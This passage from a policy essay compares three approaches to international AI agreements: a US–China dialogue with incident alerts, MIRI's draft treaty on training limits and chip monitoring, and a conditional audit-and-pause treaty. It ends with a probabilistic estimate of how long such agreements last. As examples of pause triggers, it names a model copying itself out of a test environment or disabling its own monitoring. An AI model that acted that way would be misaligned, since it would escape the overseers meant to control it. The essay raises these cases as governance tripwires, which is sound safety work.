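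It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks but mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days later, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met without publicity. They could also count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, because neither text specifies who must attend or what they must produce.

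The alert is the feature most likely to fail first. By sending one, a government that had just lost control of a model would admit a weakness to its main rival, and neither text makes silence a breach. Earlier channels between the United States and China have failed when they were most needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. China had cancelled several sets of military talks the previous August because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. The two governments also held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round before President Biden left office.

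An annex listing reportable events would help most, along with a reporting deadline and a contact on duty at all hours in each capital. Drafters could start from the two-event clause suggested earlier for a reporting treaty, which would fit on one page. There is some interest in this on the Chinese side. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, argues that the two governments should settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one fails to report. The annex should also require regular test messages. Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 tested it every hour, so each side would soon have noticed if the other had stopped answering.

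American officials might accept such an annex more readily than a limit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", but a list of events to report would not govern anyone's research.

Even with the annex, the arrangement would depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. The AI talks grew out of trade talks, and the trade truce was due to run only until 10 January 2027, although the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. A quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could interrupt the AI dialogue even without a disagreement about AI.

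There is perhaps a one-half chance that the United States would promptly alert China to an incident that China would notice anyway, such as a break-in to Chinese computers. That is below the usual two thirds because both parties are major powers and the promise is very vague. The chance is much lower for an incident inside a laboratory. The same estimates apply to China's alerts to the United States.

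### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most demanding of the three. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and sets a lower limit for the later stages of training. It allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. It requires anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep it in a registered facility. It also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

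The 16-chip rule follows from the training ban. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 29 days. A site as powerful as Colossus 2 could pass the limit in less than 40 minutes, so at such sites the agreement would depend on continuous chip monitoring that rivals cannot yet trust.

A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the monitoring under an executive council of member governments. It would track chips from the factory onwards and could inspect suspicious sites. Members could respond to a dangerous project with trade restrictions and sanctions, then with sabotage, and finally with military force. They could also use these measures against states that never joined. The threat is more credible against a small country than against either leading power, since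 neither the United States nor China is likely to bomb the other's data centres over a disputed research project.

The draft does well on several of the eight questions. It sets numerical limits, includes both essential states and gives inspectors extensive access. It does worst on how much it requires of each government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

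If governments adopted the draft, the research ban would probably fail first, because it is the hardest duty to check. Scher and colleagues still have a good reason to include it, because better methods would make permitted training runs more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in five years would produce a model as capable as one that needs about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. A training limit alone would then allow models it was meant to prevent.

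The most useful amendment would lower the training limit automatically each year unless the executive council voted to keep it unchanged. The draft already allows the limits to change, but the parties are least likely to agree on a change once they have begun to distrust each other. An automatic schedule would keep the agreement working for a while even if secret research continued.

The amendment would not work indefinitely. If the limit fell by two thirds a year, it would reach about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years, and an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that in about a week. After three years, the same cluster would still need more than two months to exceed the limit. The amendment would therefore allow roughly three years to improve the monitoring of research, or to find out that this cannot be done.

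The strict exit terms in Article XV would not help with this problem, because a secret violator would stay.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed proposals for international agreements on AI and proposed their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let AI development continue until someone found a particular project too dangerous.

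Under the treaty, once a developer's training run exceeds a compute threshold, auditors examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. If the audits show that the risks are unacceptable, an international network of government AI safety institutes can order the developer to pause.

A treaty that requires a pause only when a model fails an audit is much closer to an alliance treaty than a permanent limit is. A government gives up little when it signs, and the hard part of its promise takes effect only if that failure occurs. This makes the treaty easier to join than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. But a model that fails because it is too capable to control may also be the most valuable model in the world at the time. The government that hosts the developer would have to accept the pause just when it could gain the most by breaking its promise.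 Early compliance with the audits would be weak evidence that the government would accept the pause.

The finding of unacceptable risk is the feature most likely to fail first. Deciding what is "unacceptable" requires judgement, and the institutes that would decide belong to governments with a stake in the answer. The existing network of institutes also could not order a pause that China had agreed to respect, because China was not among the ten founding members that met in San Francisco in November 2024.

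The voting rule would matter a great deal. If five institutes each have an 80% chance of voting for a pause that the evidence justifies, they will order it only 33% of the time if all five must agree, but 94% of the time if three votes are enough. Majority voting need not produce many mistaken pauses. If each institute has a 10% chance of voting for an unjustified pause, at least three will do so less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that the institutes judge independently, which is optimistic because several might depend on the same American test results or come under pressure from the same ally.

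An automatic temporary pause would therefore help more than a new voting rule. The treaty would list in advance the results that stop further training of a model for 60 days, such as the model copying itself out of a test environment or disabling its own monitoring. A majority of the institutes could then extend the pause, and otherwise it would end. A government that wanted to continue training would have to defy a rule it had accepted before it knew whose model would fail, instead of lobbying the institutes to find the risk acceptable.

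Because tests are still immature, a list would certainly miss some dangers. The list should therefore be a minimum, and the institutes should keep their general power to order a pause for dangers it misses. A developer might also avoid running the tests, so outside auditors would have to run them.

### The three cases side by side

| | US–China arrangement | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
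|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Announced September 2026, not a treaty | Proposal | Proposal |
| Main duty | Talk, and send alerts about incidents | Stay below training limits and stop dangerous research | Accept audits, and pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| What triggers it | An undefined "incident" | Nothing: it applies every day | A compute threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk |
| Who decides | Each government for itself | The Coalition Technical Body and its council | A network of national institutes |
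| Would others see a breach? | Sometimes, if the incident reached them | Large sites yes, research hardly at all | Probably, if auditors have access |
| Likely first failure | Nobody sends the alert | Research continues in secret | Institutes will not declare the risk unacceptable |
| Most useful amendment | A list of reportable events | A limit that falls automatically | An automatic 60-day pause |
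| Durability if adopted as written | Meetings may last, alerts are doubtful | Low until monitoring of research improves | Fair for audits, low for the first pause that matters |

If all three worked as intended, the US–China arrangement would achieve the least, but it is the only one that exists. With a list of events and working contacts, it could show whether the two governments keep small promises on AI before they attempt larger ones.

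### Durability as a yearly risk

Words such as "low" and "fair" can hide disagreements between assessors. An estimate is easier to challenge when it is stated as a yearly risk of collapse. If that risk is h in every year, the chance that an agreement lasts n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts for any of the three cases.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting ten years |
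|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 60% |
| 5% for five years, then 15% | 34% |
| 10% throughout | 35% |
| 15% throughout | 20% |

The second row could describe an agreement that suits both parties at first but cannot adjust after a power shift. For the first five years it would look much safer than an agreement with a constant 10% risk, but its chance of lasting ten years is about as poor. If a scheduled revision in year five kept the risk at 5%, that chance would rise from 34% to 60%. An assessor can compare amendments the same way, and will often find that halving a large late risk improves the ten-year odds more than removing a small early one.

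Assessors who are very unsure of the yearly risk should calculate an agreement's chance of lasting at each plausible rate instead of averaging the rates. For example, if the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the chance of lasting ten years is either 82% or 11%, which averages to 46%. Using the average rate of 11% would give only 31%. The two separate results are also more useful to a government than their average, because they show how important it is to find out which kind of agreement it has.

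Nobody can yet estimate these rates for AI. No binding limit on AI has ever taken effect between states, so there are no failures or years of survival to count. Even if such agreements had a combined ten years in force without a collapse, the data would still be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a risk above 5% would take 59 years without a collapse. Ten similar agreements could reach that total in six years, but governments are unlikely to sign that many.

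More years of data might not help, because the rate would probably change. An agreement signed when the leading country is nine months ahead may face different pressures once AI systems do most AI research. Secret breaches would also distort the count. In 1985, the Biological Weapons Convention would have added ten years without a collapse, despite the secret Soviet programme. For now, a yearly risk is a clear way to state a judgement, and an assessor should always give the reasons for it.

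### Signs that an agreement is weakening

Governments seldom abandon an agreement without warning, and after signature an assessor can watch for changes in how they carry it out.

Missed meetings are the easiest warning sign to see. In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of New START's consultative commission shortly before it was due to open, and three months later it suspended the treaty. A postponement can have innocent causes, so the reason and the new date matter more than the delay. For the US–China dialogue, an assessor should first check whether the November exchange took place, then whether the governments have set a date for the next one.

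Sometimes a government stays in a treaty but reinterprets its terms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the development and testing of space-based missile defences. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that allowed testing of systems based on new technologies such as lasers. Congress refused to fund tests that would violate the older reading, and the Clinton administration returned to it in 1993. The treaty lasted until 2002, so a treaty can survive a narrowed definition if domestic opponents have the power to resist it. In an AI agreement, the terms to watch would be "training run", "incident" and "AI chip". For example, a government might stop counting reinforcement learning towards a compute threshold.

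Late notifications are more serious, because they may mean that a government reports only what others are about to discover. Iran told the IAEA about its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. Iran said construction had begun in 2007. The agency's rules required notice as soon as a government decided to build such a plant, but Iran had announced in 2007 that it would follow an older rule that allowed it to wait much longer. The AI equivalent would be a government declaring a large data centre only after satellites had photographed it. An assessor should record the dates of each event and its notification, since the gap between them may grow before any government misses a deadline.

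Suspended inspections are the strongest of these signs. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft that states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections. It formally withdrew only in November 2023, after it had invaded Ukraine. A list of treaties in force would have included Russia as a party for almost sixteen years after the treaty stopped constraining it.

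One warning sign should move an estimate only moderately. Suppose that 10% of agreements collapse within two years, and that a missed meeting precedes 60% of collapses but also occurs in 15% of the agreements that survive. After one missed meeting, the chance of collapse rises from 10% to 31%. If late notifications are equally informative and occur independently of missed meetings, the chance rises to 64% after both. In practice the two often have the same cause, such as a quarrel over Taiwan that halts all contact, so the true figure would be lower. An assessor should therefore give more weight to a second sign when it comes from a different office or concerns a different duty.
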